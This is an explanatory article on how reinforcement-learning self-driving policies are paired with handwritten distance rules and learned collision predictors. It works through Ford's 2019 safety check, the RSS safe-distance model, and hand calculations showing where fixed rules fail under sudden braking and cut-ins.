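# Safety rules and learned collision predictors around self-driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, and how they fail

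## How a car learns to drive by reinforcement, and where a safety layer sits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Researchers use it to train a self-driving car's policy, the function that picks an action, such as braking or changing lane, based on the current traffic situation. The car that the policy controls is called the ego vehicle. A policy that drives well in simulation can still choose an action that leads to a crash, and nothing in the basic method rules this out. Designers therefore add a safety layer, which is any component outside the policy that checks, forbids, replaces or penalises its actions. One common safety layer combines a handwritten rule about distance and speed with a learned model that predicts collisions.

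### State, action and reward

At each time step in training, the policy takes in the state, a list of numbers describing the traffic, and picks an action. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward and returns a new state and a reward. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulation built at Ford in which the state has 27 numbers. Twenty-four of them give the relative distance and velocity, along and across the road, of the six nearest vehicles. The other three are the speed, lateral position and lateral velocity of the ego vehicle (the one the policy drives). Each step lasts one second, and an episode (a single run of the simulation) ends after 200 steps or at the first collision.

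The designer writes the reward. In the Ford simulation it has three equally weighted parts, for speed, lane position and the gap to the car ahead, and the best possible score on each is zero. The speed part is

e^(−(v − v_des)² / 10) − 1

where v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_des the desired speed, both in metres per second. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, driving at 30 m/s earns 0, driving at 27 m/s earns about −0.59, and driving at 20 m/s earns almost −1.

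Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The Ford simulation uses 0.9. At one decision per second, a reward ten seconds away then counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward thirty seconds away about 4%. A 10-point crash penalty six seconds ahead lowers the present return by 5.3 points. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ on a short row of cells with a goal at one end. Only the last move to the goal has any value when γ = 0. Heading straight for the goal is worth no more than wandering first when γ = 1, whereas a value of 0.9 favours the shortest route.

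### Q-learning with a neural network

Q-learning is a method for estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With accurate Q-values in hand, driving is simple: pick the action with the highest value. The Bellman equation ties each value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. After every step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side, called the Bellman target, from the observed reward and next state. It then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards that target.

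Suppose the ego vehicle is catching up with a slower car, and the current estimate for "maintain speed" is −2.0. The car maintains speed and receives a reward of −0.4. In the new state, a lane change has the highest estimated value, −2.5. The target is −0.4 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −2.65. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for maintaining speed in the original situation is −2.0 + 0.1 × (−2.65 + 2.0) = −2.065, slightly worse than before.

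Such updates spread the effect of an outcome back to the moves that led to it. In Murphy's row of cells, where the goal gives a reward of 1 and each update moves the estimate all the way to the target, the first episode gives the final move a value of 1. The second episode gives the move before it a value of 0.9, and the third gives the move before that 0.81. The effect of a crash spreads back in the same way, so the algorithm may need many crashes before it gives a low value to the choice that caused them several seconds earlier.

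A table of Q-values works for a row of cells but is impractical for 27 continuous numbers, so a neural network replaces it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, which learned to play seven video games from the screen image. The network takes in a state and outputs one value per action, so a single pass scores every action. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the Bellman target. The Ford network is small by comparison, with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

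The program gathers its training data by exploring. It takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Nageshrao and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.2 over the first 7,000 of 10,000 episodes and then held it there, so the program still chose about one action in five at random at the end of training. Random manoeuvres at highway speed cause collisions, and every collision resets the simulation.

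The algorithm stores each step as a transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this. First, the network can use each transition many times. Second, random sampling breaks up sequences of consecutive moments, which look much alike in driving. Third, it dampens a feedback loop in which the policy's current behavior determines its training data. A policy that currently prefers the left lane would otherwise train almost entirely on left-lane driving.

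Another difficulty is that the target shifts with every adjustment to the network's weights, because it depends on the network's own estimate for the next state. Murphy describes such a network as "chasing its own tail". The usual remedy is to compute targets from a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and to refresh the copy only at intervals so that the targets stay stable in between.

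The Bellman target still tends to be too high, because it takes the maximum over several imperfect estimates, and the largest is often the one with the largest upward error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that if m actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.85 for twelve actions. In their double deep Q-network, the current network selects the best next action and the frozen copy supplies its value. In the example above, suppose the copy gives −3.0 for the lane change and −2.8 for braking. An ordinary deep Q-network uses the copy's maximum, −2.8, and gets a target of −2.92. The double version uses the copy's value for the lane change, −3.0, because the current network selected that action, and gets a target of −3.1.

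This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the copy is an older version of the same network and the two tend to share errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that overestimation persists for this reason. They instead trained two value functions, each learning from the other's estimates, and their method beat the double deep Q-network on 47 of 57 Atari games. The bias is dangerous in a car because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it is likely to pick a dangerous action that the network overrates.

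Driving researchers still use deep Q-networks, although the method is old by the field's standards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) train up to eleven of these networks and use a safe-distance rule to select which are active.

### The highway task

Much of the research on these safety layers uses the same simplified task, a highway with three or four lanes, moderate to heavy traffic and a few discrete actions. Ford's version simulates an endless straight road with a three-lane loop. Each episode begins with up to 30 cars placed at random within 250 metres of the ego vehicle. The policy chooses one of four speed actions (accelerate at 2 m/s², maintain speed, brake at 2 m/s², brake hard at 4 m/s²) and one of three lane actions (keep lane, move left, move right), giving twelve combinations. A lane change takes five seconds, and the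 car can abort it at any step. Ordinary feedback controllers turn the chosen manoeuvre into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same set-up, with eight actions and a state of 20 numbers.

Car-following formulas control the other vehicles. The best known, the intelligent driver model, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is shrinking. Nageshrao and colleagues added random lane changes and gave each car a random top speed. They also assumed that no traffic vehicle ever rear-ends the car ahead in its own lane. This traffic is much more orderly than real traffic, so a policy or predictor trained only on it may fail around human drivers. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations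 a model was trained on and those it encounters in use.

Three quantities recur in the handwritten rules. Closing speed is how fast the gap to another vehicle is shrinking. Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 36 metres behind a car doing 24 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s, the time-to-collision is 36/6 = 6 seconds, and the headway is 36/30 = 1.2 seconds. The Ford reward penalises any headway under 1.3 seconds, including this one.

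Time-to-collision and headway can indicate very different levels of risk. If both cars travel at 30 m/s with 15 metres between them, the closing speed is zero and no collision is predicted, yet the headway is half a second and the ego vehicle is tailgating. Time-to-collision also assumes that both vehicles keep their speeds. If the car ahead in the first example brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle does not respond, they collide after three seconds rather than six.

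### Override, mask and penalty

A safety layer can act on a policy in three ways. Suppose that, 36 metres behind the slower car, the policy picks "accelerate".

An override replaces the policy's chosen action if it fails the safety test, so the car brakes instead. A mask tests all the available actions before the policy chooses and removes the unsafe ones. The policy then takes the highest-valued action left, which might be a lane change. A penalty lets the car carry out the unsafe action, such as accelerating, but cuts the reward for that step by a large amount, which lowers the estimated value of accelerating in similar situations.

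Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that an override often takes less computation than a mask, because it needs to find only one safe action rather than the whole safe set. But the usual fallback action ignores where the car is trying to go, and a layer that steps in only at the last moment can leave the system oscillating at the edge of safety. Still, overrides performed better than masks on the benchmarks in the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That ranking may not carry over to highway driving, because the survey covers systems that can verify whether an action is safe, which neither a rule of thumb about distance nor a learned predictor can do.

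Safety layers also differ in when they act. A penalty works only in training, because a finished policy with fixed weights no longer learns from rewards. It can make dangerous choices rarer, but it cannot block one on the road. Overrides and masks can work in training, in use, or in both. In training, they prevent some needless crashes. Nageshrao and colleagues give the example of a car in the rightmost lane of a highway with a barrier beside it. With plain random exploration, the car may have to hit the barrier several times before the estimates reflect the danger. In use, the layer catches mistakes that remain after training. Ford's 2019 check on distance and speed runs in both phases.

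If a safety layer always overrides the policy before a crash during training, the policy may never learn that its own action was bad, and it will then depend on the layer permanently. Designers can counter this by combining the override with other methods, such as a penalty each time the layer corrects an action.

Shielding is a related approach from formal methods. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield either masks or overrides actions. They derived it from an abstract model of the environment and a written safety specification, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, reports the first use of shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators, although in one of them, CARLA, the shielded driver was the simulator's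 default driver rather than a learned policy.

### Why designers join a rule to a predictor

Most highway systems use safety checks that fall short of a proof. An engineer can read a distance-and-speed rule, work out by hand when it will fire, and explain afterwards why it did. But the rule uses only the current gap and speeds. Baheri and colleagues argue that surrounding drivers behave in too many ways for a fixed rule to prevent every collision, and that the rule can also block brief manoeuvres that would have been safe. A collision predictor uses recent states and a candidate action to estimate what will happen over the next several steps, a span called the prediction horizon. It can therefore react to a car drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane while the gap is still comfortable. But its reasons are hard to inspect, and it can fail to predict a crash (a missed collision) or predict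 danger where none would have followed (a false alarm). Both errors become more likely in traffic unlike its training data. Designers combine a rule with a predictor in the hope that the rule will still work at close range when the prediction fails. In Baheri and colleagues' system, the rule overrides the policy's action, while a predicted violation only adds a penalty in training.

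## Ford's distance-and-speed check of 2019

Baheri and colleagues took their rule from the highway system that Nageshrao and colleagues built at Ford, which uses the rule without a predictor. The Ford team calls it a short-horizon safety check. Each time the rule overrides the policy, the system also adds a penalty to the training data.

### The rule and its replacement actions

The check accepts a situation if

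gap − 3 s × closing speed > 15 m

If both vehicles hold their speeds for three more seconds, more than 15 metres must remain between them. A closing speed of 6 m/s therefore requires a gap of more than 33 metres, and 10 m/s requires more than 45 metres.

If the condition fails and the ego vehicle is faster than the car ahead, the check replaces the policy's speed action. The replacement depends on the time-to-collision:

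- 2 seconds or less: brake hard, at 4 m/s²
- more than 2 and up to 3 seconds: brake, at 2 m/s²
- more than 3 seconds: maintain speed

In a gradual approach, the first replacement is normally "maintain speed", because the rule fails before braking begins. Dividing the rule by the closing speed v shows that it fails once the time-to-collision drops to 3 + 15/v seconds, which is always longer than the 3-second braking threshold. Over the 15 metres between these two points, the check stops the car from accelerating but does not slow it down.

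The car from the earlier example starts at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car doing 24 m/s. The table shows how Ford's rule applies if the policy picks "accelerate" at each of the simulator's one-second steps. In each step, the gap changes at the current closing speed, and the new speed takes effect in the next step.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Time-to-collision | Gap must exceed | Action carried out |
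|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 36 m | 6 m/s | 6.0 s | 33 m | accelerate |
| 1 s | 30 m | 8 m/s | 3.75 s | 39 m | maintain speed |
| 2 s | 22 m | 8 m/s | 2.75 s | 39 m | brake |
| 3 s | 14 m | 6 m/s | 2.33 s | 33 m | brake |
| 4 s | 8 m | 4 m/s | 2.0 s | 27 m | brake hard |
| 5 s | 4 m | 0 m/s | none | no test | accelerate |

The check prevents the crash, but it leaves the ego vehicle four metres behind another car at 86 km/h, a headway of about 0.17 seconds. Because the ego vehicle is then no longer faster than the car ahead, the check lets it accelerate again. The rule alone doesn't produce reasonable following distances, which depend on the reward's headway penalty.

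The replacement actions are too mild when the speed difference is large. Suppose the car ahead is doing 10 m/s and the gap is 75 metres, where the rule is first violated. The rule detects the danger early enough, because braking hard immediately would bring the two cars to the same speed with 15 metres to spare. But Ford's replacements are one second at constant speed, one second of ordinary braking, and then hard braking, so the ego vehicle hits the slower car at a closing speed of 10 m/s.

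A related problem is that the rule, as Nageshrao and colleagues state it, depends on the gap and the closing speed but not on the action. Taken literally, the check would replace "brake hard" with "maintain speed" at 75 metres, because the condition fails whatever the policy picks. A sensible implementation would override the policy only when the replacement brakes harder than the policy's choice. The paper does not say whether Ford's code did this.

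The rule assumes constant speeds, so it can also react too late when the car ahead brakes suddenly or another car cuts in. Yan and colleagues instead define their safe distance as the gap at which the following car can still avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

### Lane changes and the abort

For a speed action within the lane, the check tests only the car ahead. For a lane change, it tests the car ahead in the current lane and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane. It never tests the car behind the ego vehicle in the current lane. A separate condition rules out moving left from the leftmost lane or right from the rightmost.

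The car does not start a lane change if the distance-and-speed rule fails for any of the three vehicles. The manoeuvre takes five seconds and the check repeats every second, so the rule can also fail partway through. If it does, the car aborts by switching to the opposite lateral action, which takes it back towards its original lane.

This makes overtaking harder, because the policy has to pull out early or slow down first. Suppose the ego vehicle, still at 30 m/s, starts to move left when it is 36 metres behind the slower car. The check allows this because the gap exceeds the required 33 metres. One second later the gap is 30 metres, and the ego vehicle aborts the lane change. If the slower car counts as the car ahead until the ego vehicle crosses the lane line, halfway through the manoeuvre, the lane change has to begin more than 45 metres behind it. A car approaching from behind in the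 left lane at 34 m/s must also be more than 27 metres away.

The rule is much looser when the other vehicle is pulling away. If the car ahead in the target lane is 5 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, the closing speed is −5 m/s, and the formula accepts any gap above zero.

Aborting a lane change is also risky, because the car behind in the original lane may have moved up. Nageshrao and colleagues do not describe any check for that car during the return. Most of this danger is absent from their simulation, where cars never rear-end the car ahead in the same lane. Hard braking is also safer in the simulation than on a real road for the same reason.

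A fixed check on lane changes can also prevent collisions by blocking the lane change altogether. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) examines cars trying to join a platoon, a convoy of connected vehicles driving close together. The researchers took policies that had been trained without a time-to-collision penalty and crashed fairly often in heavy traffic, and added a check that allowed a lane change only when the time-to-collision was at least 2 seconds. The collision rate fell almost to zero, but the cars abandoned the manoeuvre in the cases that had previously ended in a crash.

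### Two buffers for safe and unsafe experience

Ford's algorithm divides its replay buffer into a safe buffer and a collision buffer. It stores uneventful steps in the safe buffer as ordinary transitions, and crashes in the collision buffer with a fixed penalty as the reward and no next state.

An override normally produces two records. The algorithm puts the policy's rejected action in the collision buffer, with the same penalty as a real crash. It then carries out the replacement action and stores the result in the safe buffer, or in the collision buffer if the car crashes anyway.

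Training samples both safe and collision records. The algorithm computes the usual double deep Q-network target for a safe record and uses the penalty alone as the target for a collision record. Suppose the penalty is −10 (the paper doesn't give the figure). At one second in the table above, the policy picks "accelerate" and the check substitutes "maintain speed". The target for "accelerate" in that state is immediately −10. Without the check, a low value would have to spread back to this choice from later crashes.

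But the policy also learns the rule's errors. If the rule forbids a harmless action, the network learns to value that action like a crash. The records can also contradict each other. If the policy picks "maintain speed" inside the 15-metre band, where the replacement is also "maintain speed", the algorithm as written stores that action once as a crash and once as an ordinary step. The network's estimate then falls between the two targets, depending on how often training draws from each buffer. Nageshrao and colleagues do not give the proportion, while Baheri and colleagues sample equally from both.

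*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the survey of verified safety methods, compares four options for what to store. Ford's is closest to the one that keeps both a penalised record of the rejected action and a normal record of the replacement. In a simulated drone-balancing task, averaged over five learning algorithms, keeping both records reduced performance when the safety layer used overrides. Keeping only the rejected action, with a penalty, gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The survey suggests that the replacement actions may differ too much from what the policy would have done. The effect was clearest in an algorithm that assumes all its training data comes from the current policy. Deep Q-networks do not assume this, so the result is only weak evidence against Ford's design.

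The penalised records should still make the policy less dependent on the safety layer. Overrides can create this dependence, which *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns about. Ford nevertheless keeps the check on when the policy is in use, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* requires for its overriding shield.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that keeping the same safety filter on throughout does not reduce final performance if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter always keeps the system in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. Ford's check does not meet that standard, because in the 75-metre example its replacement actions lead to a crash that hard braking would have avoided.

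### What Ford's experiments found

Nageshrao and colleagues trained the policy for 10,000 episodes and evaluated it every 100 episodes. Without the check, the double deep Q-network never learned to drive acceptably and always ended in a collision. With the check, training converged after nearly 2,000 episodes. The trained system averaged a reward of about −0.025 per decision, where the maximum is zero. If the shortfall came from speed alone, the car would have been driving within about 1 m/s of the desired speed.

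It is hard to say what caused this large difference. The check prevents crashes during exploration, which makes episodes longer, and it also fills the collision buffer with examples that the other version never gets. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The reward of −0.025 is also for the policy and the check together, and Nageshrao and colleagues do not report how the trained policy drives with the check switched off, or how many collisions remain with it on. Baheri and colleagues, who reused the rule, did count collisions and found that some still happened when the rule was the only safety layer.

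Ford compared the two buffers with prioritised experience replay, a standard method that more often samples the transitions on which the network's estimates are most wrong. The two-buffer version learned only a marginally better policy.

Ford also compared the learned policy's average speed with that of two other controllers. The first was a car-following controller that used the check's replacement actions and accelerated whenever the time-to-collision exceeded 8 seconds. The second added a conventional lane-change model to the first. The learned policy was faster than both in lighter traffic, but in dense traffic all three drove at about the same speed. Nageshrao and colleagues explain that changing lanes is neither safe nor useful when the road is full. The distances in the rule support this explanation. With 30 other cars spread over 250 metres ahead and behind, in three lanes, each car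 has roughly 50 metres of lane. Even at equal speeds, a lane change needs more than 15 metres in front and 15 behind, plus the length of the car, and any difference in speed can quickly increase the gap needed.

### Retraining and the overrides that remained

A last experiment tested whether the policy could keep learning after training. The program stopped taking random actions, recorded each new override in the collision buffer, and continued to train the network at a lower learning rate. Over 30,000 episodes, the number of overrides fell steadily but never reached zero. For a policy with fixed weights, the number stayed level.

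Nageshrao and colleagues give two possible reasons. A neural network only approximates the Q-values, so it may still rate an unsafe action highest in some situations. The rules also do not adapt. The experiment can't show how much each contributes. More training or a larger network might reduce the approximation errors, but neither would change the rules.

The rule's rigidity seems to matter, because its condition depends only on the gap and the closing speed. A slower car that moves into the lane 20 metres ahead triggers an override whatever the policy has chosen. A careful policy can avoid some of these situations by leaving more room, but it cannot control other drivers. The number of overrides is also a poor measure of safety, because it shows only how often the policy conflicts with the rule. A fall in that number does not show that dangers the rule cannot detect have become less common.

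Ford planned to use this kind of retraining on real cars. *Vehicle Adaptive Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and colleagues, 2020), a patent application filed in August 2018, describes vehicles that periodically upload their safe and unsafe buffers to a server. The server retrains a copy of the system on data from many vehicles and sends the update back. The safety layer can be a set of rules or a neural network. When it estimates that the probability of a safety violation is above 50%, it can stop the car in its lane or reverse a lane change. Stopping in a highway lane is dangerous if the driver behind is not paying attention, and Ford's simulated traffic could not reveal this danger.

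### Wang and colleagues' projected paths

Another rule from the same year checks further ahead in the manoeuvre. In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use a deep Q-network only to choose between staying in the lane, moving left and moving right, while a conventional controller sets the speed. Before a lane change, the system compares the ego vehicle's planned path with the projected paths of the cars in the target lane, assuming that each car keeps its current speed and lane. If the ego vehicle would come within a set distance of any of those cars at any moment, the system cancels the lane change and keeps the vehicle in its lane.

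Ford's formula needs only the current gap and closing speed, whereas this rule checks the distance throughout the planned manoeuvre, so it can account for changes in the ego vehicle's own speed. However, Wang and colleagues do not describe a way to abort a lane change already under way.

They tested the system on a simulated three-lane highway with up to 12 other cars. Each test run was one lap of nearly seven kilometres. The deep Q-network with the rule completed eight of ten runs without a collision, compared with two for the plain deep Q-network. It also changed lanes far less often, about 9 times per run compared with 37, and drove slightly faster. A fully handwritten lane-change policy completed six of ten runs. With so few runs, the difference between six and eight is too small to mean much.

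Wang and colleagues write that all four methods they tested used the same "low-level corrector", which appears to be the component that cancels dangerous lane changes. If the plain network also had it, the rule's presence during testing cannot explain the gap between two safe runs and eight. Random lane choices with collision-avoidance constraints also did better than the plain network, finishing six runs safely despite about 153 lane changes per run.

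The rule's stated purpose was to ensure the "absolute security" of lane changes, but two of the ten runs that used it still ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues do not describe those crashes. The projection would miss any car that braked or changed lanes after the ego vehicle began to move.

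## Sudden braking and a cut-in, worked through against a fixed rule

Ford's check assumes that neither car will change speed. That assumption fails in two common manoeuvres, when the car ahead brakes hard and when a car from the next lane moves in front. The examples below are hand calculations from the published rule, not results that Ford reported. They assume that the brakes take effect instantly and that the policy keeps choosing "maintain speed", which leaves the check as the only protection. A trained policy might well slow down before the check intervenes.

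The cars in these examples move continuously. In Ford's simulator, which uses one-second steps, the first second of an emergency stop would not reduce the gap.

### The car ahead brakes

Two cars travel at 30 m/s with 20 metres between them. The closing speed is zero, so the rule requires only 15 metres and the gap passes. The leading car then brakes at 8 m/s². One second later it is travelling at 22 m/s, the gap is 16 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s. The rule now requires more than 39 metres, so the gap fails. The time-to-collision is exactly 2 seconds, and the check triggers its strongest action, braking at 4 m/s².

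This is too weak, because the leading car is slowing down twice as fast and the closing speed keeps rising. If t is the time since the ego vehicle began to brake, the gap is

16 − 8t − 2t²

which reaches zero after about 1.5 seconds. The cars collide at a closing speed of about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

Now suppose the gap is 39 metres, a headway of 1.3 seconds, just enough to avoid a penalty in Ford's reward. One second after the leading car begins to brake, the gap is 35 metres and the closing speed is again 8 m/s. The rule's check fails, but the time-to-collision is 4.4 seconds, so the prescribed action is "maintain speed". The ego vehicle doesn't brake hard until the next check, when the gap is 23 metres and the closing speed has doubled to 16 m/s. The cars collide about 3.2 seconds after the leading car began to brake, at a closing speed of 21 m/s. The longer gap leads to a worse crash because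 the leading car has had more time to slow down.

Braking hard one second earlier would not have prevented this crash, but it would have reduced the closing speed at impact to about 19 m/s. If the ego vehicle could brake at 8 m/s², the extra second would have prevented the crash. It would have stopped with 9 metres to spare if it began braking at the first violation, but crashed at 16 m/s if it followed Ford's thresholds and waited for the next check.

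Braking at 8 m/s² is realistic for a car on a dry road, but Nageshrao and colleagues include no braking harder than 4 m/s² in their vehicle model. The table therefore also includes two cases in which the leading car brakes at only 4 m/s².

| Starting gap | Leading car brakes at | Rule first fails | Ego vehicle brakes hard | Collision | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 m/s² | 1 s | from 1 s | 2.5 s | 14 m/s |
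| 39 m | 8 m/s² | 1 s | from 2 s | 3.2 s | 21 m/s |
| 20 m | 4 m/s² | 1 s | from 2 s | 3.5 s | 8 m/s |
| 39 m | 4 m/s² | 2 s | from 3 s | 4.8 s | 12 m/s |

The leading car has better brakes, and the check also triggers braking too late. It starts to brake when the time-to-collision drops to 3 seconds, but the time-to-collision overestimates the time left whenever the car ahead is still slowing down.

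A stationary vehicle is a harder case. At 30 m/s, the ego vehicle first violates the rule 105 metres away from the stationary one, but it needs 112.5 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so even an immediate order to brake hard would come too late. This can happen on a highway when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a queue of stopped traffic.

### A car moves in from the next lane

In a cut-in, another car changes lanes into the space ahead of the ego vehicle, which can leave a dangerously short gap within a second or two. The US road-safety agency NHTSA linked this kind of lane change to 338,000 crashes, or 6.69% of all light-vehicle crashes, according to *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022).

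Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s, and a car in the next lane is 25 metres ahead and doing 20 m/s. That car begins to drift sideways and crosses the lane line 1.5 seconds later, when the gap is down to 10 metres. To lose 10 m/s of closing speed at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs

10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m

The self-driving car has only 10 metres, so even if it brakes the moment the line is crossed, it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 4.5 m/s. Ford's checks run once a second. If the next one comes half a second after the crossing, only 5 metres remain and the closing speed at impact is almost 8 m/s.

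If the self-driving car had braked when the other car first moved sideways, it would have used the same 12.5 metres of the 25 available. But Ford's check does not account for the drifting car until that car counts as the one ahead. The policy could in principle learn to slow down for a drifting neighbour, because its state includes sideways distances and velocities, but the check does not use them.

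If the same rule applied to cars in neighbouring lanes, the check would intervene every time the ego vehicle tried to pass a slower lane of traffic, because at a closing speed of 10 m/s the rule requires a gap of more than 45 metres. A useful rule has to distinguish a car that is moving into the ego vehicle's lane from one that is staying in its own.

### The RSS safe distance

A rule can allow for the leading car's braking in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule at the driving-technology company Mobileye and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Nageshrao and colleagues describe Ford's safety rules as similar to it. However, Ford's distance condition has no term for how hard either car can brake, while the RSS formula depends on it:

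d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, and a is its maximum acceleration during that delay. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The next table applies the formula to the first example, with both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of one second, no acceleration, and braking at 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the leading car.

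| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes | 30 m |
| ½ a ρ² | extra distance if it accelerates during the delay | 0 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) | its braking distance | 112.5 m |
| v_f² / (2 b_f) | the leading car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.25 m |

The safe distance is 30 + 112.5 − 56.25 = 86.25 metres, over four times the gap in that example. If the ego vehicle might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, the safe distance rises to about 103 metres.

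RSS also prescribes what to do when the distance is too short. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead never brakes harder than b_f or drives backwards. This holds because a collision can occur only after the distance has become unsafe, and at that moment the distance is, by definition, still just long enough for the prescribed response to prevent a collision.

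How soon and how hard the ego vehicle brakes matters as much as its starting distance. Suppose it starts 87 metres behind the leading car, just over the safe distance, but uses Ford's check. The leading car brakes at 8 m/s², and the check still passes after one and two seconds. The check first fails at three seconds, when the time-to-collision is 2.1 seconds, and the ego vehicle then brakes at only 2 m/s². It brakes hard a second later, but hits the stationary leading car at about 24 m/s. With RSS, it would have started braking hard after one second and stopped just short of the leading car.

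*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) criticises emergency braking systems that rely on time-to-collision for the same reason. In its extreme example, a car travelling at 10 m/s follows another travelling at 9.99 m/s. The closing speed is so low that a system set to brake at 2 seconds to collision would not brake even at a gap of 3 centimetres. Ford's 15-metre minimum prevents this, but it is the same at every speed, whereas the distance a car covers before its brakes come on grows with speed.

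### How RSS treats a cut-in

For cars in different lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance. It treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both sideways and along the road. The ego vehicle can therefore pass a slower car in the next lane, even though they are too close along the road, as long as there is enough room between their sides.

The sideways formula assumes that both cars may accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways motion. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, used a response time of 0.75 seconds, sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², and a margin of 0.3 metres. With those values, two cars driving straight need 1.4 metres between them, and they need 3.4 metres if one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s. If they start 1.6 metres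 apart, a drift of about 0.1 m/s makes the sideways distance unsafe.

Such a rule can react well before a car crosses the line. It could also react to harmless wobbles within a lane, so RSS counts sideways movement as zero when a car soon returns to the same position within a narrow band.

When two cars side by side get too close, the basic rule is that each must stop moving towards the other. An ego vehicle driving straight already complies, so the car cutting in is the one that must act. If it keeps moving in, another rule requires the ego vehicle to brake or steer away if that would avoid the accident without causing a different one.

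In the cut-in example, suppose the self-driving car starts braking one second after the other car begins to drift. The gap is then 15 metres and braking at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres, so it avoids the crash with 2.5 metres to spare. To choose such a manoeuvre, RSS uses a very simple forecast of the other car's movement, in which that car keeps its current acceleration until it stops and otherwise carries on as before.

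### Safe or in the way

The 86-metre distance depends heavily on the assumption that the ego vehicle brakes half as hard as the car ahead. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the two braking distances cancel and only the response time matters:

30 + 56.25 − 56.25 = 30 m

The required gap is almost two-thirds shorter than before, although the traffic and speeds are the same. Choosing 30 metres because the car can brake at 8 m/s² is risky if the road is wet. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² while the leading car still brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit that car at a closing speed of about 16 m/s.

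Keeping an 86-metre gap for safety slows down everyone else. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep that gap at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with about 3,100 at a gap of 30 metres. In Ford's densest traffic, with roughly 50 metres of lane per car, an 86-metre gap is hardly possible. Other drivers would keep cutting in, and the ego vehicle would have to brake each time.

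Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If the formula assumes that the car ahead can brake without limit, every moving car has to be treated as stationary, and normal traffic becomes impossible. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a defence of RSS, describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". This is fair, but it means the proof alone cannot show that a particular car is safe, because someone still has to choose the values and conditions on the road have to match them.

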